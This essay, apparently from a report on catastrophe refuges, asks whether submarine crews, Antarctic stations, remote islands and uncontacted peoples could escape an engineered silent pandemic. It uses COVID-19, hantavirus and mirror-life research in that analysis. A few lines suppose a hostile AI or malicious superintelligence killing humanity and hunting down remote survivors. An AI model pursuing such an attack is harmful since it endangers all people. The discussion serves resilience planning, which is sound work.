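Early detection allowed Gunnison and American Samoa to close in time, but a pathogen might be designed to evade detection. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three kinds of threat, all airborne in its scenarios. A fast one spreads and kills before anyone can produce vaccines or drugs. A silent one infects much of the population before people have visible symptoms. A saturating one multiplies and persists in the environment. A remote community could still close when it heard news of a fast threat. It would get no such warning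 of a silent one, and if the threat were saturating, there would be no date when it was safe to reopen.

A silent infection that later turns deadly has a partial parallel in nature. Many saiga, an antelope of Central Asia, carry a bacterium that normally does them no harm. In unusually hot and humid weather it has caused mass deaths, killing up to 60% of the species. The species survived, but an attacker would presumably aim to kill a larger share.

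Patel and colleagues assume near-worst-case pathogens and a near-best-case response, in which governments act quickly and the public complies. Under these assumptions, they find defence plausible against all three. For the silent threat, they propose routine genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten large international airports, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. This system would look for any suspicious organism, including unknown ones, and could give isolated communities back some of their warning. But governments might not act on a wastewater signal when nobody was ill.

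### Mirror life

Mirror life, the most debated candidate for a saturating threat, does not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA with right-handed sugars and their proteins almost entirely with left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of a company that studies mirror proteins, told Science Focus that scientists have neither the ingredients nor the recipe for one.

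In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack them. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* adds that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems. If so, the theory about scarce hosts would not apply, because the bacteria would not need human hosts. Many of the researchers had at first expected mirror bacteria to starve outside a laboratory, since much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness, but they concluded that the bacteria could find enough usable food.

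That conclusion is now disputed. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, 2026) modelled competition between mirror and ordinary microbes and found that a shortage of usable nutrients and competition from established species would severely limit mirror microbes in a broad range of conditions. In July 2026 Agashe, Binder and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the original warning, replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* that this result came mainly from models in which both kinds of microbe die at the same rate.

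Agashe and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium needs only to reproduce faster than it dies. Suppose that predators, viruses and other enemies cause four-fifths of the deaths in a stable population of ordinary bacteria. A mirror bacterium that escaped them all could establish itself with just over a fifth of the ordinary growth rate. Mirror bacteria can invade in the models by Pla-Mauri and colleagues that include a predator. Pla-Mauri and colleagues think this result applies mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators, while Agashe and colleagues say that predators and other enemies are normal in surface waters, living soils and the bodies of animals. Agashe and colleagues seem right about the models, but neither group can measure how a mirror bacterium would grow in real soil.

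Other scientists are just as divided. Of the experts Cara (2026) interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, one was "terrified" and another took the threat "not at all" seriously, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. The second answer is about how soon the danger might arrive, not how bad it would be. Participants at a National Academies workshop in September 2025 listed basic open questions, including how an immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms could survive in nature. In early work on defences, *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports that existing antibiotics would probably fail. It also reports that mirror-image fragments of bacterial proteins can provoke strong antibody responses when combined with the right additives, though nobody can yet test whether those antibodies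 would protect anyone.

Mirror bacteria in the soil would threaten a sheltered group and its crops, with no obvious end to the danger. But they might spread slowly enough for people to detect them and prepare before they arrived, which would not be possible with a human disease that spread unnoticed.

### When isolation would have to begin and end

Isolation protects people from a silent pathogen only if it begins before the infection reaches them. If a share *p* of the population is already infected and *n* people, chosen at random, enter a shelter, the chance that none of them brings the infection in is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hundred people, that chance is about 37% if 1% of the population is infected, and about one in 38,000 if 10% is. An infection that doubled every three days would go from 1% to 10% in about ten days. Even at 10%, a group of ten would have a 35% chance. Smaller groups are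 therefore more likely to be free of infection, but they are less able to sustain a population afterwards.

A quarantine for new arrivals would have to last longer than the silent period, unless the group had a test that could detect an unknown infection. A group that was already isolated would face the same risk each time it accepted a visitor, a replacement or someone returning from leave. Deliveries could also bring the pathogen in if it could survive on them. If the silent period were long, isolation would therefore protect only people whose last outside contact came before the release and whose next came after everyone else had fallen ill.

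How long sheltered people must wait before coming out depends on where the pathogen can live. If it needs human hosts and kills nearly all of them quickly, it may be gone within weeks or months of the last infection, so a deadlier disease can mean a shorter wait. The wait would be longer if some carriers stayed infectious for years, or if many people survived outside and had children who became new hosts. People inside would find it hard to tell when the danger was over, and they would come out with no immunity.

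A reservoir could postpone a safe exit indefinitely. *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats* points out that an infection can die out in one population and return to it later from another. A year without human cases would be little evidence that leaving was safe if the pathogen was still circulating in animals. The Panamanian golden frog already faces this problem. Conservationists took some into captivity as the chytrid fungus spread, and they breed there, but nobody has seen the species in the wild since 2009 and the fungus is still in the streams. People sheltering from a pathogen with a reservoir would need a vaccine, a treatment or lasting protection outdoors, and would have to make it with the equipment and knowledge they had brought with them.

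## Would submarine crews and Antarctic stations outlast a pandemic?

Submarine crews, Antarctic winter staff and sailors on long voyages go weeks or months without outside contact. Some of them could already be out of reach when a silent pathogen began to spread. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, counts people working on submarines among the groups that already serve to some extent as refuges. But their isolation is temporary, and sometimes someone is already infected when it begins.

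### How many people, and for how long

Navies keep the positions of their submarines secret, so outsiders can only estimate how many people are under water on a given day. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, count 130 to 150 nuclear-powered submarines worldwide and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any time. With 100 to 150 people on each, between 3,500 and 10,500 people would be at sea. A table in the same paper lists only ten boats and about 1,000 people. The US Navy has 14 Ohio-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and try to stay undetected on patrol. Eight to ten of them are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. At 155 people each, they carry about 1,200 to 1,550 people. Britain and France usually have one missile submarine each at sea as well, so a world total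 of a few thousand submariners at sea is plausible.

A French missile patrol lasts about 60 days, and British ones used to last about 80. Britain now has too few working boats to relieve its crews on time. Forces News' *Record-breakers* reports that a British submarine came home in April 2026 after 205 days. The Royal Navy (2026) says 140 people were on board. Turchin and Green had given three months as the longest known time under water.

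Antarctica has about 4,000 workers in a normal summer, and nearly 74,000 tourists visited in the 2019–20 season, according to *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*. Far fewer stay for the winter. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* reports at least 1,000 people at 38 stations in the winter of 2020. Ships and aircraft can't reach most stations then, so nobody there can leave early or bring in an infection. At Ukraine's Vernadsky station, 12 to 15 people stay for up to 13 months, according to *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*.

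Merchant sailors are much more numerous: the shipping associations BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping counted about 1.9 million in 2021. But most cargo ships call at a port every few days or weeks, and pilots, dockers and inspectors come aboard each time. Some fishing vessels stay out for many months, but they often meet other ships to hand over their catch and take on supplies.

| Group | People | Usual time without contact | Food | Sex and age |
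|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine crews on patrol | perhaps a few thousand | 2 to 7 months | stores designed for about 3 to 4 months | mostly young men |
| Antarctic winter staff | about 1,000 | up to 8 or 9 months | at least the whole winter | mostly men of working age |
| Merchant crews | about 1.9 million in all | days to weeks | one voyage and a reserve | about 1% women, of working age |

### Turchin and Green's case for submarines

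A nuclear submarine can extract oxygen from water and make fresh water from the sea, and its reactor runs for years without new fuel. Turchin and Green argue that this makes it an unusually good refuge, and that it would be cheap because navies have already built and tested the boats. A submarine can also move away from danger, and infected or hostile survivors would find it much harder to enter than a bunker. Turchin and Green propose that navies first put more women in the crews and stock the boats with seeds, tools and practical books. Later, navies would convert a retired boat into a dedicated refuge for $100 million to $1 billion.

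Turchin and Green identify food as a main limit on how long a submarine crew could stay isolated, and calculate how long supplies would last if a boat carried them in place of its missiles. An Ohio-class boat was built to carry 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes. If each of the 155 people on board needs 5 kg of food and other supplies a day, the crew uses 775 kg a day, and 1,416 tonnes would last 1,827 days, or five years. Turchin and Green think a submarine could also go about that long without an overhaul in port.

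The estimate overstates how much food would fit in the missile tubes. Rocket fuel is much denser than packaged food, so the space for a 59-tonne missile would hold well under 59 tonnes of food. The boats also now carry only 20 missiles each, although the four unused tubes could presumably hold food. But 5 kg a day is a comfortable allowance. Turchin and Green note that 600 g of dry rice contains about 2,100 kilocalories, so a crew that lived mainly on staples such as rice could last much longer.

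No navy has made this conversion, and the boats now at sea have far less food. British missile submarines reportedly have storage for three to four months of food (Navy Leaders, *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record*, 2025). A patrol of nearly seven months therefore needs extra food packed into other spaces, smaller meals or a delivery at sea. EurAsian Times' *'Serious Loss Of Life' Feared By Medics* relays reports that one British crew ran so short of food that medical staff feared deaths. A delivery would end the crew's isolation. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) distinguishes closed refuges, which permit no interaction with outside regions, from open ones, which permit some, and a submarine that takes on supplies at sea is briefly an open refuge.

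Turchin and Green put the chance that submarines would save humanity at between 1 and 10%, depending on the catastrophe, though they judged this figure rather than calculating it. They also write that a submarine is useful as a refuge only if some habitable land remains for the crew to settle, and that a malicious superintelligence would always be able to defeat one. Their case for submarines is therefore strongest for a pandemic that nobody follows with further attacks.

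### How infections get into closed groups

In July 2020, 57 of the 61 people on the Argentine trawler *Echizen Maru* tested positive for the coronavirus after 35 days at sea, the South China Morning Post reported. All of them had tested negative and then quarantined for 14 days at a hotel in the port of Ushuaia. A provincial health official said the crew had had no contact with dry land but that supplies had come from Ushuaia, according to the Washington Examiner's *At sea for 35 days, sailors mysteriously contract coronavirus*.

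A chain of infections, like those on the ships of 1918, could explain this outbreak. If each case infected two others after five days, the virus would take about 25 days to spread through a crew of 61. The first few cases could easily have passed for colds or caused no symptoms. The negative tests came before the quarantine, so they would have missed anyone who caught the virus at the hotel. The virus may also have come aboard with the supplies. The case is good evidence that five weeks at sea don't prove a crew is healthy, but not that one person can carry the virus unnoticed for that long.

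Two port calls may have been enough to bring COVID-19 aboard the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*. The ship left Toulon in January 2020 and from February to April stopped only in Cyprus and at Brest, according to *Investigation of a COVID-19 outbreak on the Charles de Gaulle aircraft carrier*. In April, the Associated Press reported that more than 1,000 of the ship's sailors had caught the virus.

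Once COVID-19 got aboard a ship, it usually infected many people but seldom all of them. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the on-ship transmission of the COVID-19 mass outbreak*, found 38 cases in a crew of 85 on a South Korean warship. More than 60% of the crew caught it in each of three outbreaks on ships off Brazil, according to *COVID-19 outbreaks among crew members in non-cruise vessels anchoring in Salvador, Brazil*. On the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, 687 of 3,711 people had it by late February 2020, and 378 of those had no symptoms, according to *Epidemiology of COVID-19 Outbreak on Cruise Ship Quarantined at Yokohama, Japan* (2020). The passengers had spent much of the outbreak confined to their cabins, which a submarine crew could hardly do, because they share bunks, air and a galley and have to run the boat.

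Submariners nevertheless did well at keeping the coronavirus out. By July 2020, fewer than 0.5% of the US submarine force's 24,000 members had caught it, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Submarines, usually ideal for disease spread, have kept COVID-19 at bay* (2020). The force's commander credited discipline and not wanting to let crewmates down. But the crews knew about the virus, and discipline would help much less against a disease nobody had noticed yet.

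An outbreak on the expedition ship *Hondius* is closer to the case of a silent infection. The ship left Ushuaia on 1 April 2026 to cross the South Atlantic, according to TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026). The WHO (2026) learned of a cluster of severe illness on board on 2 May, and eventually counted 13 cases of Andes virus, three of them fatal. The virus normally spreads from rodents, and the first patients had probably caught it on land before boarding and passed it to others on the ship. One passenger fell ill after landing on Tristan da Cunha, among the most remote inhabited islands in the world, which had to send a sample to Britain to confirm the infection. Health workers isolated the patient, and nobody else there caught the virus. Andes virus spreads poorly between people, so this is weak evidence of what a more contagious disease would do. Still, the ship brought a dangerous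 infection to an isolated community before anyone could identify it. Health authorities followed the ship's contacts for 42 days, three times as long as the trawler's quarantine.

### COVID-19 and colds in Antarctica

The 1,000 or more people who wintered in Antarctica in 2020 had no cases of COVID-19. This was a success but not a severe test, because when most stations closed for the winter, only a small share of the world's people had caught the virus, governments already knew about it, and expeditions had begun to cut back travel.

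The infections came with the next summer's arrivals. In December 2020, Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins station reported 36 cases, in 26 soldiers and ten civilian maintenance workers. *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* (Liggett, Frame and colleagues, 2024) puts the eventual number at 58. Three people on a Chilean navy support ship that had sailed in the area also had the virus. At many stations that year, staff left cargo untouched for 72 hours and disinfected it, and visitors stayed away from residents, so the virus apparently got past precautions meant to stop it.

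Later outbreaks followed the same pattern. At Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, 16 of 25 vaccinated researchers tested positive in December 2021, a week into their expedition. Argentina's Esperanza base had 24 cases in January 2022. That November, about 10% of the people at McMurdo, the large US station, had caught the virus, as had 20 of the 21 people at France's Dumont d'Urville. National programmes reported no deaths, which Liggett and colleagues attribute partly to vaccines and careful medical screening. All these outbreaks came in the season when planes and ships were running. They are strong evidence that stations become infected when they receive visitors, but they provide no evidence about infections that last through a winter.

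In 1969, colds broke out at a British Antarctic base that had been isolated for 17 weeks. Fourteen men aged 21 to 35 had stayed for the winter on Adelaide Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula. The last aircraft left on 18 March, and nobody had a cold until one man fell ill on 14 July. Others then fell ill one by one. *An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base* (Allen, Bradburne and colleagues, 1973) gives the number of patients as six in its summary and eight in its detailed account, out of the 12 men still at the base.

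Allen and colleagues suspected a virus because the illness seemed to pass from person to person, but they never found one. They tried to grow it from nasal samples and gave the samples to ten volunteers, only one of whom developed a doubtful cold. The samples had spent ten weeks at 4°C on the voyage home, so any virus in them may have died. The virus might have survived the winter in someone's airways, or on soiled handkerchiefs left in suits that the men put on at midwinter. Allen and colleagues thought the handkerchiefs were an unlikely source, because the outbreak began three weeks after midwinter and two men who left the base soon after the celebrations stayed well.

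Researchers at the South Pole found stronger evidence in 1978. They recovered parainfluenza viruses, which cause colds and similar illnesses, from both sick and healthy people throughout a winter of eight and a half months. People fell ill in two rounds, after 10 and 29 weeks of isolation. Some respiratory viruses can therefore persist in a small, healthy group for far longer than an ordinary quarantine.

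If a group had contact with the outside after a release, two weeks or even four months without illness would not prove that nobody was carrying the pathogen. Staff at a station cut off from the outside before the release could pass an old cold virus around all winter, but they could not carry a pathogen they had never been exposed to.

### Two months of silence

Suppose a pathogen starts to spread on day 0 and nobody falls visibly ill until day 60. A submarine crew that is three weeks out on day 60 sailed on day 39, when the infection had been spreading for more than five weeks. If 1% of people had it by day 39, a crew of 150 chosen at random would have about a 22% chance of sailing without it. If 10% had it, the chance would be about one in seven million. Sailors would have no reason to be careful before a patrol, so they would probably spend those days with family and friends, like everyone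 else.

If the disease takes two months to develop in each person, an infected crew might live a few weeks longer than people ashore. The separate trigger in *AI 2027* might not reach a submerged boat. The crew would then be alive on day 60 but might still be in danger.

Now suppose instead that the crew sailed three weeks before day 0. If it has met nobody since, it cannot have the infection. By day 60 it has been at sea for 81 days, so if it sailed with 90 days of food, it has enough for nine more days, or perhaps a few weeks on short rations. A traditional British patrol would have ended on day 59, and a French one on day 39, so either crew would have gone home to an infected port before anyone knew about the infection.

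| | Submarine, three weeks out when illness appears | Submarine, three weeks out at release | Antarctic station, five months into winter when illness appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last outside contact | day 39 | day −21 | day −90 |
| Exposed before isolation? | possibly | no | no |
| Time isolated by day 60 | 21 days | 81 days | 150 days |
| Must resupply | about day 129 | about day 69 | relief due about day 174 |

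The safest crews therefore have the least food left. If a boat carries food for *F* days and the silent period lasts *S* days, a crew that sailed before the release has at most *F* − *S* days of food left when people start to fall ill. With *F* = 90 and *S* = 60, the crew has at most 30 days. A crew with supplies for 205 days would have up to 145, which might be long enough for the disease to die out on shore if it needs human hosts.

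The Antarctic station is much better placed. If it is five months into winter on day 60, its last visitor left three months before the release. On Adelaide Island's 1969 schedule, the first aircraft would be due nearly four months after the illness appeared. By then the staff would have heard about the pandemic by radio and could refuse to let anyone who came land. But this protection depends on the season, because staff who arrived after day 0 could bring the infection, and the whole station would then be isolated with it for the winter.

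Submariners might know less than the people at the station. A retired admiral told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The National, that French crews who had sailed before the coronavirus spread in 2020 were probably unaware of it, because commanders withhold bad news until the last two days of a mission. Commanders receive news at sea, but none would arrive during a silent period. If most people ashore then died within hours, the captain might notice only that the messages had stopped, and could easily suspect a nuclear war. A crew that surfaced to look for help would be in danger from the first survivors it met.

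### Survivors, but poor founders

Some of these people would very probably outlive the first wave of a pandemic. Antarctic winter staff have the best chance if they closed their stations before the release, and a few submarine crews might also outlive it. Merchant crews are far more numerous, but most would call at an infected port during a two-month silent period. The groups most likely to escape contain between several hundred and a few thousand people in total, if the season is right.

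Submarine crews and Antarctic groups would make poor founders of a population, mainly because so few of them are women. *Human social isolation and stress*, a review of research on isolated groups, describes submarine crews as mostly young men and Antarctic groups as small and mostly male. The 14 men on Adelaide Island, for example, could not have founded a population. The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010 and had selected 50 for the Ohio class by 2016. Turchin and Green estimated that this meant only a few women on each boat, too few for a lasting population. The number has grown since, and in 2024 the navy commissioned its first attack submarine designed for crews of both sexes. But if ten of the 155 people on a boat were women and each had six children, the next generation would have only 60 people.

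Cruise ships have many more women. The *Diamond Princess* had about 200 women in its crew, whose average age was 37, and about 1,450 among its passengers, who were mostly too old to have children. But cruise ships are among the least isolated vessels at sea because they stop at a new port every few days.

Antarctic survivors would have trouble leaving as well. Most stations have no ship that can cross the Southern Ocean, and nobody can grow enough food on the ice. People on the coast might live for a while on seals, penguins and fish, as some stranded explorers did, while those inland would have only their stores. Survivors from several stations could join together, but many stations are hundreds of kilometres apart, and a dozen people with little fuel would struggle to make the journey.

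A submarine can at least travel. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green suggest that its crew could use a remote island as a base and power a settlement from the reactor. If the pathogen had died out on land, the crew could also collect tinned food, seeds and tools from deserted ports. An inhabited island would offer more, because the sailors could join a community with women, children and people who knew how to live there. But the islanders would have good reason to keep the submarine offshore. Turchin and Green warn that ships may carry infected people around the oceans for months after a catastrophe, and a crew just back from a long patrol would be unable to prove that it wasn't infected.

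## Would remote islanders and uncontacted peoples escape infection?

Some remote islands have families, gardens and fishing boats, so their people could live without the outside world for much longer than a submarine crew. The same is true of uncontacted peoples, Indigenous groups that avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. Many of these communities are hundreds or thousands of kilometres from a city. But visitors carry infections, so the risk depends mostly on how many people arrive during the silent period. Distance helps mainly by keeping that number low.

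### Pitcairn during COVID-19

Pitcairn, a British territory in the South Pacific, had 31 residents in 2023, about half of them over 60. The nearest port and airport are on Mangareva, about 36 hours away by freighter, and the nearest referral hospital is in Tahiti, more than 2,000 km away. Usually fewer than 20 passenger sailings reach the island each year, with at most 12 passengers each. *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024), written by the island's doctor, its nurse and a WHO official, describes what happened there during the pandemic.

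The islanders brought in strict border measures on 12 March 2020. For the next two years they admitted almost nobody except returning residents. Anyone who came had to quarantine before departure, at sea and on arrival, and take tests before sailing and after landing. Only one patient went to Tahiti for treatment in 2020. Cargo ships kept coming, and one brought vaccines in May 2021. Of the 44 people then on the island, 37 accepted them.

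Pitcairn reopened its border on 31 March 2022. In July two returning residents tested negative on the ship and positive on shore later the same day. Two of their close contacts also caught the virus, but the outbreak ended there. In April 2023, after several cruise ships and yachts had visited, 16 people, about half the population, tested positive. By June 2024 nobody on the island had died of COVID-19 or gone to hospital with it.

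As with Princeton's 68 cases in 1918, the lack of deaths is weak evidence of protection, because 20 cases could easily cause no deaths by luck. The two years without a case are more impressive because they show that a few dozen people with one doctor and one nurse can keep out a very contagious virus if they know about it. Griffiths and colleagues add that the islanders farm, fish and are used to late supply ships, so they worried less about shortages than people who rely on imports. But Britain sent tests and vaccines, and gave each permanent resident a monthly credit of about NZ$556 to replace lost tourism income.

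Pitcairn would be much less safe from a pathogen that nobody had noticed. Twenty sailings a year is about three every 60 days, so full ships would bring 36 passengers in that time. The chance that none of them had the infection would be about 70% if 1% of travellers carried it over that period, and about 2% if 10% did. Cruise ships and yachts would bring more visitors.

### The last places without the virus

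Oxner (2020) reported that eight Pacific island states were apparently still free of the coronavirus at the end of October 2020. Early in 2022, The Independent still listed Nauru, Tuvalu, Micronesia, Tokelau, St Helena and Pitcairn among the places without a recorded outbreak. By June, every Pacific island country had recorded at least one case, according to Policy Forum (2022), although the territories of Tokelau and Pitcairn had not.

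| Place | People | Outbreak or first cases | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga | about 100,000 | early 2022 | aid ships had come after a volcanic eruption |
| Chatham Islands | about 600 | March 2022 | the virus was spreading in the rest of New Zealand |
| Micronesia | 115,000 | July 2022 | travel restrictions had lasted well into the year |
| Pitcairn | fewer than 40 | July 2022 | residents returned after the border reopened |
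| Marshall Islands | about 42,000 | August 2022 | travel restrictions had lasted well into the year |
| St Helena | about 4,000 | August 2022 | the government had lifted its rules |
| Tuvalu | about 11,000 | November 2022 | the first two cases had no link to recent travel |
| Tokelau | about 1,500 | December 2022 | ship passengers tested positive in quarantine |

Several of these places chose to accept the risk. St Helena had community spread after it lifted its restrictions, according to SBS's *These islands are 24 hours away from their nearest neighbour*, and Palau and Kiribati had it soon after they eased theirs, according to the website Chikin Melele. Closure was expensive and kept families apart, so governments reopened as more people were vaccinated. If a new disease were killing nearly everyone outside, a government would have no vaccine and little reason to reopen, so these decisions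 are poor evidence that islands can't stay closed.

Tonga's experience is more worrying because it shows that a small country that can keep a disease out may still have to let people in during another emergency. Its outbreak began after ships brought aid for victims of the eruption, according to WebJosh's *These Countries Have Zero Covid Cases, Says WHO. See List*. Pacific Island Times (2022) reported that the infected passengers in Tokelau, which has no airport, had come on a ship that also carried guests from a wedding in Samoa.

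COVID-19 spread fast once it got past the border in the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu. The Marshall Islands caught its first cases in border quarantine in 2020. On 8 August 2022 health workers found six cases in the capital, and a week later the country's total had risen to nearly 4,000, Fortune (2022) reported. Tuvalu went from two unexplained cases to 443 in seven days, according to ReliefWeb's *Tuvalu responds to the country's first community transmission of COVID-19* (2022). The virus must have been spreading in both places before anyone found it. Keeping a pathogen off an island therefore matters far more than trying to contain it once it arrives.

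### One ship and three remote islands

In 2026 passengers from the *Hondius*, the expedition ship with the Andes virus outbreak, reached three of the world's most isolated communities in about a month. The first passenger died on 11 April, according to *Hantavirus outbreak* (2026). According to The Star's *British paratroopers lead airdrop onto Tristan da Cunha for suspected hantavirus case* (2026), the ship called at Tristan da Cunha from 13 to 15 April, and the man who fell ill there did not report symptoms until the 28th. He had been off the ship for about two weeks by then.

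About 40 passengers on a cruise ship with a hantavirus outbreak disembarked at St Helena nearly two weeks after the first death, and nobody traced their contacts, according to News On AIR's *Hantavirus outbreak forces cruise passengers to leave ship at St Helena* (2026). One of them, an American woman, then flew from San Francisco to Tahiti and Mangareva and took a ship to Pitcairn. According to The Express Tribune's *Passenger from hantavirus cruise quarantines on remote Pitcairn Island* (2026), French Polynesia's government said she had not told it about her possible exposure. She had no symptoms, and the islanders quarantined her.

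Tristan da Cunha and Pitcairn are in different oceans, more than 10,000 km apart, but they attract the same travellers. Pitcairn advertises itself to people "seeking truly remote horizons". Tristan's website records visits by two yachts at Easter 2026, the *Hondius* in April, and a research and supply ship in October. The islanders held a welcome party for the October ship (Green, 2026, *SA Agulhas II visitors' activities 2026*). An infection among the small community of expedition tourists could reach several of the remotest islands before it reached many inland towns.

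Illness can also bring outsiders to an island. Tristan has 221 people, no airstrip and a medical team of two. When the patient's oxygen ran critically low, the British army dropped six paratroopers, two clinicians and supplies onto the island, according to the UK government's *Military conducts daring parachute drop to deliver critical medical support*. During a silent period, rescuers like these could be carrying the pathogen. After a global collapse nobody would come, which would make infection less likely but leave the sick without help.

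### How isolated are uncontacted peoples?

The most detailed recent count, *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by the campaign organisation Survival International, reports credible evidence of at least 196 uncontacted peoples or groups in ten countries. More than 95% of them live in the Amazon, and 124 are in Brazil. At least two, and possibly as many as ten, live in West Papua, the Indonesian half of New Guinea. Reports from Papua New Guinea, the island's other half, are still unconfirmed. If all the unconfirmed reports worldwide are right, the total is about 225.

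Some uncontacted groups have only a few members. The largest known are the Mashco Piro in Peru, with about 750 people, and the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, with about 500. If the average group had 50 members, 196 groups would have nearly 10,000 people in total, probably more than submariners at sea and Antarctic winter staff combined. The groups include women and children, and they get everything they need from their own land.

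But some "uncontacted" groups occasionally meet neighbours or raid nearby villages, and most have acquired metal tools by trading, stealing or finding them. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil seem to meet other uncontacted peoples regularly. In 2024 dozens of Mashco Piro appeared on a riverbank a few miles from logging concessions. According to Survival International, loggers threaten 64% of uncontacted groups, drug traffickers 32% and missionaries 16%. Its count of these groups has risen from at least 70 in 2000, partly because such intrusions force people into view. An infection from a city would usually have to pass through a logging camp or a neighbouring village first, and transmission might stop along the way. But a pathogen with a long silent period would have time for several such steps.

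Even so, a small group can stay hidden for decades. In 1973 an epidemic killed Ngu Surira's husband and much of her Cinta Larga community in Brazil. She moved deeper into the forest and lived alone with her two sons for more than twenty years, until loggers with bulldozers nearly ran them over in their home. Officials persuaded the family to move to a village where she had relatives, and her younger son soon died of flu.

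The Sentinelese are better protected because they live alone on North Sentinel, an island in the Indian Ocean about the size of Manhattan, and attack people who try to land. Turchin and Green estimate that they probably number fewer than 100. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. In 2025 a would-be influencer landed briefly without meeting anyone. At a rate of three known incidents in twenty years, the chance of one in any given 60 days is about 2.5%. The true chance is higher, since people fish illegally near the island and some landings may go unrecorded, but a visitor would also have to be infectious and come close enough to pass the disease on.

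### Disease after contact

COVID-19 killed some of the best-known survivors of earlier contact in Brazil. Aruká, the last man of the Juma people, had survived a 1964 massacre that left only a handful of Juma alive. He died of the disease in 2021. Karapiru Awá, who had spent about ten years alone in the forest after gunmen attacked his family, died of it in July of that year at 75. Both men had been in contact with outsiders for decades, so their deaths don't show that the virus entered any uncontacted group. Nobody could test those groups, and an outbreak among them might have left no record.

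When ordinary infections get in, they can destroy a people. Of the Brazilian Amazon's Indigenous peoples who survived contact, three quarters lost more than 80% of their population, according to Survival International. During a 1973 epidemic, 69 Cinta Larga went to look at a settlers' town. Disease killed 38 of them, and the survivors carried the infection home. In 1981 the Brazilian official Sydney Possuelo prepared for contact with the Arara people with doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, but people still died.

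This lack of immunity matters less if the engineered pathogen is new and kills nearly everyone, because people in São Paulo would have no immunity to it either. It would matter more after the pandemic. An uncontacted group that had escaped infection could still lose most of its members to measles or flu if it met other survivors.

| Community | People | What protects it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
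| Pitcairn | 31 residents in 2023 | few sailings, local food, control of landing | supply ships, tourists, travel for medical care |
| Tristan da Cunha | 221 | no airstrip, long sea voyage | cruise ships, dependence on outside medical help |
| Sentinelese | probably fewer than 100 | own island, attacks on intruders | illegal fishing, missionaries, influencers |
| Mashco Piro | about 750 | forest, avoidance of outsiders | loggers, encounters on rivers |

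### Turchin and Green's criteria for islands

In their 2019 paper on islands, Turchin and Green describe an ideal refuge as several thousand kilometres from large settlements, away from shipping routes and preferably without an airport. It would have 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, fresh water and its own energy. They also want a mountain at least a kilometre high, stable geology, a climate that will remain habitable, a protected harbour, laws that allow building, and a way to keep intruders out. They chose 15 of Earth's perhaps one million islands to compare.

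One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, 3,000 km from Réunion and with no airport. But its roughly 45 inhabitants work at a scientific station, so it resembles an Antarctic base more than it does Pitcairn. It also has no large trees, and Turchin and Green warn that survivors without materials to build ships could be trapped there forever. Tristan da Cunha is not among the 15, although it is very remote and has a population of the right size. It lacks a good harbour, and a volcanic eruption in 1961 temporarily forced everyone to leave. Neither problem would matter much in a pandemic, and a poor harbour might even help.

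Turchin and Green wanted islands that could survive many kinds of catastrophe, so some of their criteria have little to do with disease. But they recognise that an airstrip can bring infection as well as evacuees, and that migrating birds can carry bird flu to islands no ship visits. Birds later carried it to South Georgia (2023) and Kerguelen (2024), where it killed seals and seabirds. Guards and quarantine would not keep out a human pathogen that birds could carry.

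### Many islands and a deliberate attacker

Turchin and Green also argue that the number and variety of islands make it likely that someone will survive, even without preparation. If 200 isolated communities each had an independent 1% chance of escaping infection, the probability that at least one would escape is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The chances are not fully independent, though. One ship's passengers can connect islands in two oceans, as those on the *Hondius* did, and groups that live close together in the Amazon could infect one another. A single event or flaw that defeats many refuges at once (a common-cause failure) would make the real probability lower.

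The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to reach these communities, but a deliberate attacker can target even places as remote as Pitcairn. If such targeting cut each community's chance of escape from 1% to 0.1%, the probability that at least one of the 200 escaped would fall to about 18%. Turchin and Green suggest that pursuing small remote groups that posed no immediate threat might take more resources than a hostile AI would spend, but they add that this could change over time.

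The objection is strongest for inhabited islands, whose locations and populations are public, and weaker for uncontacted groups. Outsiders know some of these groups only from footprints, abandoned shelters or gardens, and Survival International withholds details of where they live to protect them from missionaries and influencers. There are 196 confirmed groups and possibly 225 in all, so an attacker could probably overlook five easily. If those five were widely separated and each had an even chance of not catching the disease from its neighbours, the chance that at least one would escape is about 97%.

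## Would bunkers, purpose-built shelters or closed borders hold?

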